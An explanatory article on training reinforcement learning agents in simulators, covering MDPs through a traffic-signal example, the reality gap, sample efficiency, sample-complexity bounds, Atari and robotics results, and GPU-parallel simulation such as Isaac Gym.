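# Training Reinforcement Learning Agents in Simulation: Data Needs, Transfer to the Real World and the Choice of Simulator

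## What is a simulator to a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After it acts, the agent receives a number that scores the result, but it is not told what the right action was. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Researchers have applied the method to board games, walking robots, cars and traffic lights. An untrained agent makes thousands of mistakes, and on a real robot or a real road these can cause damage or injury. Most agents therefore learn in a simulator, a program that takes the place of the environment, and are used in the real environment only afterwards, if at all.

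### A junction as a decision problem

A computer might control the traffic lights at a four-way junction to keep vehicles from waiting. Traffic engineers sort the movements through the junction into phases, which *VissimRL* (2026), a paper on a training framework for signal control, defines as sets of movements that can proceed together without conflict. A common arrangement has four phases: straight-ahead traffic from north and south, left turns from north and south, and the same two for east and west. Every 10 seconds the computer picks the phase for the next 10 seconds. Its control program is the agent, and everything else, including the drivers, is the environment.

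The *state* of the junction, s, is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next, such as each vehicle's position and speed and how long the current phase has run. The *action*, a, is the phase the controller picks. Ten seconds later the junction is in a new state s′, and the step from s to s′ is a *transition*. In the set-up of *MARLens* (2024), a tool for inspecting learned signal controllers, all lights stay red for the first 3 of the 10 seconds whenever the phase changes, leaving 7 seconds of green instead of 10.

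After each transition the controller receives a single number, the *reward* r. For this junction, let r be minus the total time that vehicles spent standing during the interval, so ten cars standing throughout give a reward of −100. Other choices are common. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites a systematic review of 26 years of work in which 30% of studies rewarded short queues, 13% low delay and 9% short waiting times.

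A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In current work it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. Real traffic has no end, so researchers studying a junction choose a convenient length, such as an hour or a day of simulated time. In an hour, the agent makes 360 decisions.

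The controller should not simply grab the best reward on offer at each decision. Suppose the north–south queue has nearly cleared while cars pile up to the east. Staying put might bring rewards of −80, −100 and −120 over the next three intervals. Switching costs 3 seconds of red at once and might bring −110, −60 and −50. Judged on the next interval alone, staying wins. Over three intervals it loses badly. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

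Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, the discounted rewards over the three intervals add up to about −283 for staying and −212 for switching, so the controller switches. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts and the controller stays. In the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step, which gives the agent a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. For the junction, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 decisions, or a little over three minutes, and γ = 0.99 gives about 17 minutes. The choice of γ therefore determines whether the controller takes any account of a jam that will build up over half an hour.

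Put together, these pieces make a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions and R the reward function. T gives the probability of each next state:

T(s, a, s′) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The Markov condition is that s′ depends only on s and a, not on anything earlier. A state that leaves out relevant information can violate it. *MARLens* defines the state as queue length alone, which is practical, but a queue of six cars at eight in the morning grows faster than the same queue at eleven. Unless the state also includes the time of day and the approaching traffic, T changes over time.

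### What the controller can see

A junction controller's detectors give it an *observation*, o, rather than the full state. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses a typical one, consisting of the number of halted vehicles in each lane and their accumulated waiting time, plus the current phase and the time since it began. The paper describes this as information that a practical deployment would have, but that is true only where the detectors reach the end of the queue. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for signal controllers, puts the coverage of loop detectors (wire coils in the road surface) at between a few metres and about 35, and that of video detectors at roughly 60. If cars are 4.3 metres long and half a metre apart, 35 metres holds seven of them. Queues of eight and thirty cars then produce the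 same reading, though they call for different decisions. Detectors also break. In a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loops cited in *Sim2Signal*, a quarter reported no data at all.

A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, formalizes this situation as the tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, b₀, γ). Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s, o) = Pr(o | s) is the probability of each observation in each state. Since the agent never knows the state for certain, in theory it does best by maintaining a *belief*, a probability distribution over states that starts at b₀ and changes with every action and observation. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". In practice, the policy uses only the latest observation or a short history of observations, which discards some information. An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the whole state.

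Much of the traffic literature uses "state" for what is formally called an "observation". The distinction matters mainly when comparing a simulator, which holds the position of every car to the centimetre, with a real road, where only detector readings are available.

### The simulator and its three privileges

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as a software implementation of an environment's dynamics in which interactions are free of consequences. The program computes the next state, the observation and the reward, and no real driver waits at a red light. In the symbols above, the simulator's T_sim and O_sim approximate the T_real and O_real of the road.

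SUMO, an open-source simulator that computes the movement of each vehicle, typically advances in steps of one second. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) describes how an agent controls traffic lights in SUMO: a script reads the traffic measurements, the agent chooses an action, the script sets the lights, SUMO advances a fixed number of steps, and the agent receives its reward and updates its policy. The table T for a junction would be far too large to write down, but most algorithms need only samples from it, which the simulator draws one transition at a time. The policy receives a list of numbers and outputs a phase, whether the junction is real or simulated.

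A simulator differs from the real world in what the engineer can do with it. Vandergrift and colleagues name three operations that are possible only in a simulator.

A simulator can run many copies of the same junction in parallel. A hundred copies, each with its own random arrivals, yield 36,000 decisions per simulated hour, compared with 360 per hour from the real junction, and one policy can train on all 36,000. A hundred real junctions in a city would not provide equivalent data, because each has its own layout and traffic, and a mistake at one affects its neighbours.

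Some simulators can be reset to a chosen state. According to the *SaveAndLoad* page of SUMO's documentation, a script can save the traffic situation to a file and load it later. An engineer can therefore save the moment when the eastern approach is about to jam, try one signal phase, then reload and try another, which is impossible on a real road. The saved copy is slightly imperfect because SUMO does not save the internal state of its lane-changing model, and vehicles that have not yet set off must be loaded from the original input files.

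A simulator can sample several outcomes of the same action. By default, the traffic simulator SUMO does not save its random number generators with the traffic, so a reloaded run unfolds differently from the first. Loading the same moment fifty times and choosing the same traffic-light phase each time shows the range of results that choice can have, which separates a good decision from a lucky one. With an extra option, SUMO saves the generators too, and the reloaded run repeats the first.

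Theorists classify environments by the access they give the learner. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. With *online* access, the learner can only start an episode and follow it. A *local simulator* also lets it return to any state it has already visited. A *generative model* returns a sample for any state and action the learner chooses. Real environments give online access. A generative model gives the strongest access but is often unavailable even in software, because, as *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) points out, the agent may not know which states exist or are plausible. For example, a randomly generated state of a traffic junction could have two cars in the same place. Local access avoids this problem because the agent returns only to states it has visited, and most simulators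 can easily provide it by saving checkpoints.

Researchers routinely run parallel copies of a simulator, but resets are less common. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that almost all work on algorithms ignores the extra information a simulator offers. Part of the reason is that researchers disagree about whether using it is fair, which depends on whether they want to solve the simulator itself or use it as a stand-in for learning after deployment. All three operations are fair for a policy that finishes learning before it is deployed.

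### Fidelity and the two gaps

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator reproduces the features of the real system that matter to the task. For a traffic-signal controller that counts queues, the colour of the cars doesn't matter, but the second or so that drivers take to move off after a green light matters a good deal.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Its main parts are a difference in dynamics and a difference in perception, which they write as averages over the situations that arise in the real environment:

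G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

Here E denotes the average and D is some measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Sources of the gap include friction, sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands.

The *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy. Write J(π) for the return that policy π earns on average in a given environment. Then

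G_perf = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

A small reality gap does not guarantee a small performance gap. A simulator might be accurate in every respect except that its drivers move off the instant the light turns green, so it underestimates the delay each switch causes. A policy that rarely switches the lights would lose little on the real road, but one that switches at every opportunity would be affected by the error up to 360 times an hour. Training pushes towards frequent switching because the simulator rewards it more than it should.

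A large reality gap can also coexist with a small performance gap. A fixed-time controller, for example, runs through the phases by the clock and doesn't use detectors, so its performance will be the same even if the simulated detectors are very inaccurate.

Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers in CityFlow, another traffic simulator, and then ran them in SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They measured average travel time, not return. At a junction in Hangzhou, a controller trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return each action will bring, had an average travel time of 113.8 seconds in CityFlow and 114.1 in SUMO. For PressLight, another learned controller, the average rose from 112.2 to 120.5. The difference between the simulators was the same for both controllers, yet travel time increased by 0.3 seconds with DQN and 8.3 with PressLight. The small DQN increase may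 overstate how well the simulators agree, because the team had calibrated the vehicle parameters to bring travel times together and had selected the saved policies for their match.

In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, Antonova and Cruciani (2017) trained policies in simulation for a Baxter robot to turn a tool in its grip by swinging its arm and loosening its fingers. They wrote a simple simulator from a few equations of motion, adding up to 10% noise to the friction values and up to 10% random delay to the commands. The resulting policy succeeded in about 93% of trials on the real robot with the tool they had modelled and about 83% with a second tool of different material. Policies from V-REP, an established and supposedly high-fidelity robot simulator, failed completely, with the robot swaying the tool and dropping it. Antonova and Cruciani attribute this to V-REP's simplified treatment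 of how the robot carries out commands. By the definition of fidelity above, V-REP was the less faithful simulator for this task, however good its general physics. The comparison covers one task on one robot, and Antonova and Cruciani were testing their own simulator against another.

A policy can have a small performance gap and still perform badly. A controller that holds every light at red does equally badly in the simulator and on the road, so its gap is close to zero. Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of transfer as minimising G_perf, but J_real(π) also has to be high. Because the gap is an absolute value, it also does not show whether a policy does better or worse on the road than in the simulator, and doing better is rarely a problem.

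### Where simulators come from

A team that wants to train the junction controller has roughly three options. It can use an *established simulator*, one that a whole field maintains and uses; for traffic, the obvious candidate is SUMO. It can build the junction in a *game engine*, software that provides rendering, physics and an editor for making video games. Unity, for instance, has a toolkit called ML-Agents that connects a game scene to a learning algorithm. Or it can write a *custom simulator* that runs fast because it leaves out whatever the task does not need, as researchers at Apple did for driving with Gigaflow. These categories can overlap. *Smart Traffic Signals* (2025), for example, compares learned and fixed-time lights in a custom simulation that uses Pygame, a Python library for simple games. Pygame draws the cars but has no traffic model, so they follow rules the team programmed.

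## Why does reinforcement learning need so much experience?

A junction controller that decides every 10 seconds makes about 3.2 million decisions a year. DQN, the algorithm that brought reinforcement learning to wide notice in 2015, made 50 million decisions while learning to play a single Atari video game. The junction controller would take about sixteen years to make that many.

*Sample efficiency* is how well an algorithm performs for a given number of steps in its environment. It is low in reinforcement learning partly because of the task and partly because of how particular algorithms use their data.

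### Finding a reward and tracing it back

An agent learns only from what it has tried. At first its policy is close to random, so it has to find good behaviour by chance before it can learn to prefer it. At the junction this happens quickly, because every decision brings a reward. When the reward comes only at the end of a long correct sequence, it can take impractically long. An agent choosing at random among four actions gets one particular sequence of 20 right about once in 10¹² attempts. Many algorithms explore by usually taking the action they currently rate best and occasionally a random one. This helps little here, because the random actions rarely combine into the correct sequence.

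In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It did much better than a standard algorithm on games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained hard, which the researchers attributed to sparse rewards and long chains of decisions.

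Designers can add intermediate rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The goal was to win, but Berner and colleagues also rewarded the system for things like collecting resources, and they report that these extra rewards were important for training to succeed. Designers have to choose such rewards, and Berner and colleagues think theirs probably influenced how the system played.

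When an agent receives a reward, it has to work out which of its actions led to it, a problem known as *credit assignment*. If the eastern approach jams at twenty to nine, any of the previous two hundred decisions may have caused it, and the return combines the effects of them all. The problem is far worse in Dota 2, where OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions per game. Berner and colleagues first trained an agent with a discount factor of 0.9993, a horizon of about three minutes of play. When they continued training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, it won more often than the version they had started from, though the gains shrank at the longer horizons. But a longer horizon also adds more unrelated events to every return.

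### Noisy gradients and moving targets

Many algorithms adjust the policy directly by following an estimate of the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights would raise the average return:

∇J(π) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ) · (Gₜ − b(oₜ)) ]

Here Gₜ is the return that followed action aₜ, and b is a *baseline*, the return the agent would normally expect after observing oₜ. If an action did better than the baseline, the update makes it more likely. The average E is over everything that could happen under the policy, so the algorithm has to estimate it from the episodes it has seen. The error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times the data.

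The samples can be very noisy. Suppose the return at the junction varies by about 300 from one run to the next because arrivals are random, and that in some situation one phase is better than another by 10. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 5 takes around 7,000 tries of each phase in that situation alone.

A larger batch of samples per update reduces the noise, but with diminishing benefit. Berner and colleagues compared batches of 123,000 and 983,000 time steps. With the larger batch, the agent reached a given level of skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates, but each update used eight times the data, so training took roughly three times as many samples in total. The larger batch still suited them better because they could produce samples in parallel and were short of time.

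DQN and its relatives have a different problem. They learn a function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, by moving it towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The target contains Q itself, so it shifts whenever the network changes. The usual remedy is to compute the target from an older copy of the network, which keeps the target fixed for a while but delays the spread of new information.

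The maximum also biases the target upwards. Suppose all four phases are really worth −200, but the network's estimates have random errors of about 10. The highest of the four will average about −190, and the algorithm takes that as the value of the next state. Chen and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. In the usual network design, a positive reward for action a in state s also raises the estimate for a in the similar state s′. The maximum then tends to pick a again, which raises the target for s, and the cycle repeats. They show that if one transition keeps being replayed, its estimated value climbs towards a limit of r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the estimate for a single reward of 1 could approach 100. They break the loop by barring the target from reusing an action that has just earned a positive reward.

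The data also change as the policy improves. The agent reaches situations it has never seen, and a network that has closely fitted the old ones can be slow to adapt.

### Using data once or many times

An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from data produced by the current policy or one very close to it. The policy gradient above is an average over what happens under π, so once π changes, the old episodes come from the wrong distribution. PPO, the most common on-policy algorithm, collects a batch, makes a few small updates to the policy and then discards the batch.

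An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from data that some other policy produced, including its own earlier versions. DQN can do this because its target uses the estimated value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next. It stores transitions in a *replay buffer* and samples from them repeatedly. The *replay ratio* is the number of updates per environment step. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the original DQN made one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, while BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), a 2023 descendant, does best at a ratio of 8.

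OpenAI Five was trained with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. In small-scale tests early in training, using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times sometimes prevented the agent from learning to play competently at all. Samples from about eight versions behind the current network, only minutes old in a run of many months, also slowed training significantly. Berner and colleagues therefore aimed to use each sample about once.

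Off-policy learning also has limits. Chen and colleagues found that as the replay ratio rises, a few of the network's weights grow disproportionately large, and they link this to the network losing its ability to adapt. Their program detects this growth and resets the affected layers.

The choice between the two depends largely on how easily steps can be collected. If a simulator produces them with almost no effort, little is lost by discarding them, and PPO is simple and dependable. Steps are much harder to collect on a real robot or a real road, so off-policy methods are the natural candidates there.

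### The rate for a small, finite problem

Theorists have worked out how many samples a simple version of the problem requires. Assume a finite number of states S and actions A, rewards between 0 and 1, and a generative model, which the learner can query at any state and action. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analysed a plain method. Draw n samples for every pair of state and action, estimate the transition probabilities by counting, and solve the estimated problem as if it were the true one. To bring the error in Q below ε for every pair, with high probability, the method needs about

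SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in total, times a logarithmic factor.

Returns can be as large as the horizon, β = 1/(1 − γ), so an estimate of the next state's value from n samples is off by up to about β/√n. If these errors added up over β steps, the total would be β²/√n, and keeping it to ε would take n = β⁴/ε². That was the best earlier result for this method. Azar and colleagues improved on it by noticing that the variance of a whole return is at most β². If the steps share that variance evenly, each has a standard deviation of about √β. The total error is then about β × √β/√n, which gives n = β³/ε².

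With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, there are 10,000 state-action pairs and β is 100. The largest possible return is also 100, so ε = 1 means an error of one per cent. Each pair needs 100³, or a million, samples, which makes 10¹⁰ in total. If each sample took 10 seconds, like a decision at the junction, collecting them one after another would take about 3,200 years. The logarithm and the constants in the proof raise the guaranteed figure to around 10¹³, though constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary.

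If the allowed error ε is always one per cent of the largest possible return, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the horizon β rather than to its cube, because ε also grows with the horizon. The total is 10⁹ samples for γ = 0.9 and 10¹¹ for γ = 0.999.

Azar and colleagues also tried to prove that no algorithm could do better, but Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the 2013 proof. They give a new lower bound for learners that fix their sampling plan in advance, and a matching guarantee for the plain method at any useful level of accuracy. Together, these settle the rate for such learners up to a constant factor. For learners that choose each sample based on earlier ones, a separate lower bound from 2020 has the same cubic dependence on the horizon.

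These results describe the worst case, and a practical task can be much easier. The hard problems that Azar and colleagues built for their lower bound contain states that mostly lead back to themselves, so small errors compound. The guarantee also requires an accurate value for every state-action pair, including those in situations a sensible policy would never enter. And it treats each state as unrelated to the others, whereas some of what a neural network learns about a queue of eleven cars also applies to a queue of twelve.

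A practical task can also be much harder. A junction with eight lanes and up to 20 waiting cars in each has about 38 billion states before counting the signal phase. At a million samples per state-action pair, learning would be impossible without generalizing between states. The generative model also removes the exploration problem, because it lets the learner sample any state without having to reach it.

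### Landmark runs in years of play

The well-known successes of the 2010s relied on simulation to supply the large amounts of experience they needed. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compiles the figures for Atari. In 2015, DQN used 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second (the paper gives the unit as hours, evidently a slip). By the time of the survey, the largest runs used 90 billion frames per game, or 47.6 years of play.

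Training still became faster. DQN trained for nine and a half days, while MuZero, a 2019 system from DeepMind, processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, about 1,900 times as many frames per second. Algorithms also improved, and Dorner estimates that the number of frames needed to match a fixed score halved every 10 to 18 months. Scores rose about twice as fast for researchers who set no limit on frames as for those who kept to 200 million, so Dorner concludes that roughly half the progress came from using more data.

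OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, on about a million frames per second. That is about 16,000 years of play if these are frames of the game, or about 66,000 years if they are the agent's time steps, which each last four game frames. OpenAI's announcement at the time gave 45,000 years.

OpenAI Five was trained and used in the same game, so it never had to cross a reality gap, but a robot hand trained in simulation does. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained policies entirely in simulation and then used them on a physical five-fingered hand. OpenAI estimated the simulated practice at roughly 13,000 years. Some of the practice was needed because the training program kept making the simulated conditions more varied, so that the policy would cope with the real hand, and the policy had to practice under every variation.

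### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark tests the opposite approach, giving the agent only 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or an hour and 51 minutes of play. DQN had 500 times as much. The benchmark excludes games that need elaborate exploration or long memory, so it is a weak test of exploration.

Researchers convert each score so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human player. They usually report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, because extremely high scores on a few games would otherwise dominate the average.

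In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an interquartile mean of 1.070, against 1.045 for BBF. Their agent beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games, and BBF did in 12. The margin is small, and BBF has a much higher plain mean, 2.247 to 1.799. The comparison also omits EfficientZero V2, a strong method that plans with a learned model, so it doesn't establish which method is best overall, but it does show that two hours of play can now be enough for an agent to reach human level in a typical game from the set.

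The agents need more computation to do this. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues published MeanQ-BBF, which trains five copies of BBF's network side by side and averages their estimates, so that random errors partly cancel. To save computation, they ran everything at a replay ratio of 2 rather than 8, which explains why BBF scores lower in their results than in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

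| Agent | Weights | Interquartile mean | GPU time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

Making the network wider made the agent worse, probably because it overfitted its two hours of data. The ensemble gained 0.12 but took about eight times the GPU time, partly because training each of its five members requires target estimates from all five.

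Whether it is worth doing more computation per step to learn from fewer steps depends on where the steps come from. A computer can run an Atari game far faster than real time, so generating more frames usually takes less time than doing more computation on the frames already collected. If each step takes ten seconds at a real junction, a graphics processor has plenty of time for the extra computation between decisions.

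### Learning inside a learned model

An agent can also build its own simulator. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, it acts in the real environment, trains a network to predict the next state and the reward, and practises inside this network, where it can take many simulated steps for each real one. It then returns to the real environment with a better policy and gathers new data to correct the network.

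The best-known family of such methods is Dreamer. Its third version, DreamerV3, handled more than 150 tasks with a single algorithm, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Atari 100k, DreamerV3 scores 0.490 and DIAMOND, which generates detailed images of the game, scores 0.641. Both score lower than BBF, which does not practise in a model of the game.

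The weakness of a learned model is its accuracy. Jeen (2024) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, that a simulator learned from data is only approximately right and can be "pathologically incorrect" outside the situations in its data. Training a policy in the model makes this worse, because the search for high returns leads the policy to situations where the model predicts returns that are too high. At the junction, a model fitted to ordinary mornings would have to extrapolate to predict what happens when a policy holds one approach at red for ten minutes.

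Researchers still disagree about how far better models can fix this. Jeen contrasts the "big world" hypothesis, that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately, with the view that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Either way, an agent that learns in a model still trains in simulation, but the simulator is one it learned rather than one engineers wrote, and it has its own reality gap.

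### Learning on the robot itself

Some robots have learned without a simulator. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran Dreamer on a physical four-legged robot, which learned within about an hour to roll off its back, stand up and walk. In *A Walk in the Park*, published the same year, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine got the same type of robot walking in about 20 minutes with an off-policy algorithm and no learned model. At 20 decisions a second, an hour yields 72,000 decisions, fewer than an Atari 100k agent gets.

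Later work moved on to handling objects. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on tasks such as fitting a memory module into a computer's motherboard. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the arms succeeded almost every time. But people had supplied demonstrations beforehand, and they took over the controls during training whenever an arm was going wrong.

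These results show that reinforcement learning does not always need a simulator. But the conditions were favourable in every case, because attempts were short, failure did little harm, success was easy to detect and a person stood by. Each robot also learned only one skill or a few related ones. Simulation is still attractive for walking because thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and researchers now train humanoids that way in about 15 minutes.

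### Starting from demonstrations

A robot can also avoid much of the trial and error by copying. In November 2026 NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a general model for controlling robots, pretrained on recordings of people and robots at work. It predicts both the robot's next movements and what the camera will see next. The second prediction lets the model learn from videos of people, which contain no motor commands.

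Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstration of the task. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded in 71% of attempts on average, and with five, in 95%. Completing a task at least once is a lenient standard, and the average success rate without demonstrations was 40%, according to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of data.

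The tasks are mostly assembly and careful handling. 易 reports that a robot learned from human demonstrations alone to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, succeeding 65% of the time. Another arm put together a toy truck in 60% of attempts after training on demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. When a separate reasoning model planned and checked the steps, the system successfully assembled each of three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts.

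Three minutes of new data is enough only because the model was pretrained on so much other data. 易 lists about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of robots controlled remotely by people. The video alone is 46 years long, close to the 47.6 years per game of the largest Atari runs in Dorner's survey. As NVIDIA increased the amount of human video, its measure of progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Pretraining still requires a lot of experience, but people provided most of it, and the same recordings can be used for many tasks.

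General-purpose AI models are another approach. 易 cites a score of 74.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of robot tasks, but the model took 18.56 seconds to produce each response, which is too slow to balance a robot or catch a slipping part. A fast version of GR00T 2 needs about 0.12 seconds.

Demonstrations have not replaced simulation in the final stage of training. Docca describes how MicroAGI, a robotics company, uses reinforcement learning to improve GR00T 2 at swapping Ethernet cables with a robot arm. The training takes place in a simulator that AI agents build and calibrate for the task.

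Traffic light control is harder to learn without a simulator than robot arm control. At 10 seconds a decision, the 100,000 decisions of the Atari benchmark would take under twelve days, but the policy starts out nearly random and real drivers would sit through its mistakes. Twelve days would also include few accidents, no change of season and perhaps no road works. Recordings of past traffic help less than their volume suggests. Jeen lists small and homogeneous datasets as one of the main obstacles to learning from real-world data, and a junction that has run on the same timetable for ten years has data about only one policy.

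## How does a simulator supply that much experience?

A walking robot's policy typically sends new commands to the motors 50 times a second. At that rate, one robot would have to walk for about 231 days without a break to collect a billion steps. If 4,096 simulated robots walked at the same time, each no faster than a real one, they would collect a billion steps in about 1.4 hours.

A simulator saves time by running many copies of a robot at once, so no single copy has to be fast. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to cross stairs, slopes and obstacles. They simulated 4,096 copies of it on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of similar calculations at once. The run totaled 147 million time steps, equal to 34 days of walking for a single robot,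 with each copy contributing 12 minutes. The whole run, including learning, took under 20 minutes, so the copies moved at roughly real speed.

*Throughput* is the number of simulated steps per second, summed over all copies, and it depends heavily on the robot. In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) measured up to 700,000 steps per second on one GPU for a simple four-legged "ant", 200,000 for a humanoid and 150,000 for a robotic hand turning a cube. With 16,384 hands on the GPU, each moved at less than a sixth of real-time speed. Much of the computation goes into contacts, because the simulator has to work out which bodies touch and what forces result. Rudin and colleagues found that simulation took twice as long in the first minutes of training as at the end, partly because untrained robots keep falling over.

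Simulating cameras takes extra computation because the simulator must draw images. Shacklett, Wijmans and colleagues (2021), in *Large Batch Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots to find their way through scanned buildings at 19,000 images per second on one GPU. They drew the views of up to 1,024 robots as tiles of one large picture and let many robots share each building in memory. They calculated that this gives 26 years of experience per day for a robot that takes two images a second. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, the same number of steps would be about one year.

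A junction controller gains less from copies alone, because it decides only every 10 seconds. At real speed, 4,096 simulated junctions would take about 34 hours to make the 50 million decisions that DQN made on one Atari game. Traffic copies therefore also have to run faster than real time. This is easier for traffic than for robots, because a simulator that moves cars once per simulated second computes far less than one that updates a robot's legs 200 times per simulated second.

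### One pass through the training loop

In Rudin and colleagues' set-up, the GPU's memory holds large tables with one row per robot, and each operation works on all the rows at once.

1. The policy network reads all 4,096 observations together and gives each robot a target position for each of its 12 joints.
2. A small network that imitates the real motors turns the targets into torques, and the physics engine moves every robot forward by 5 milliseconds. Four such steps fill the 20 milliseconds until the next decision.
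3. The program computes each robot's new observation, which includes its speed, its joint angles and the height of the ground at 108 points around it. It also computes the reward, a weighted sum of nine terms, of which the main ones reward the robot for moving at the commanded speed.
4. It adds the observations, actions and rewards to a buffer.
5. It resets any robot whose body has hit the ground or whose 20 seconds are up. The others carry on, because the simulator accepts a list of rows to change and leaves the rest alone.
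6. After 24 passes, the buffer holds 98,304 transitions. PPO goes through them five times in four chunks, which makes 20 small updates, and then empties the buffer.

The cycle repeats 1,500 times, at less than a second per cycle.

PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return and uses the prediction as the baseline in the policy gradient. If the program treats a reset at the 20-second limit like a fall, the reward in the training data stops suddenly for a robot that is walking well. The critic cannot predict this because the observation does not include the elapsed time. Rudin and colleagues therefore added the critic's prediction of the remaining return whenever time ran out, which raised the total reward by 10 to 20%.

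### Why physics and learning share a chip

Older systems ran the physics on the computer's main processor (CPU) and the neural network on the GPU. *RL-Scope* (Gleeson, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) measured where the time went. On a simulated two-legged walker, PPO spent 46% of its training time in the simulator, while SAC, an off-policy algorithm, spent 13%. In the frameworks it compared, the GPU was calculating at most 14% of the time. The CPU took on average 3.6 times as long to issue the GPU's instructions as the GPU took to carry them out.

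Standard monitoring tools can overstate GPU use. In a program that learned Go with 16 parallel workers, the usual tool reported 100% GPU use, although each worker's GPU calculations took only 20 seconds out of as many as 5,080. The tool counts an interval as busy if anything ran on the GPU during it.

Moving only the physics to the GPU does not solve this. Makoviychuk and colleagues describe four transfers per physics step in such a system. The robots' states go to the CPU, which computes observations and rewards. These go back to the GPU for the policy network, the network's actions go to the CPU for conversion into motor commands, and the commands return to the GPU. Rudin and colleagues cite a finding that transfers can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own processing.

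Isaac Gym removed the data transfers by letting the neural network read the physics engine's memory directly, and its successor, *Isaac Lab* (2025), keeps that design. Makoviychuk and colleagues repeated an OpenAI experiment in which a simulated hand turns a cube. OpenAI had used 384 CPU machines and eight GPUs for 30 hours, and Isaac Gym reached a similar result in about an hour on a single, newer GPU.

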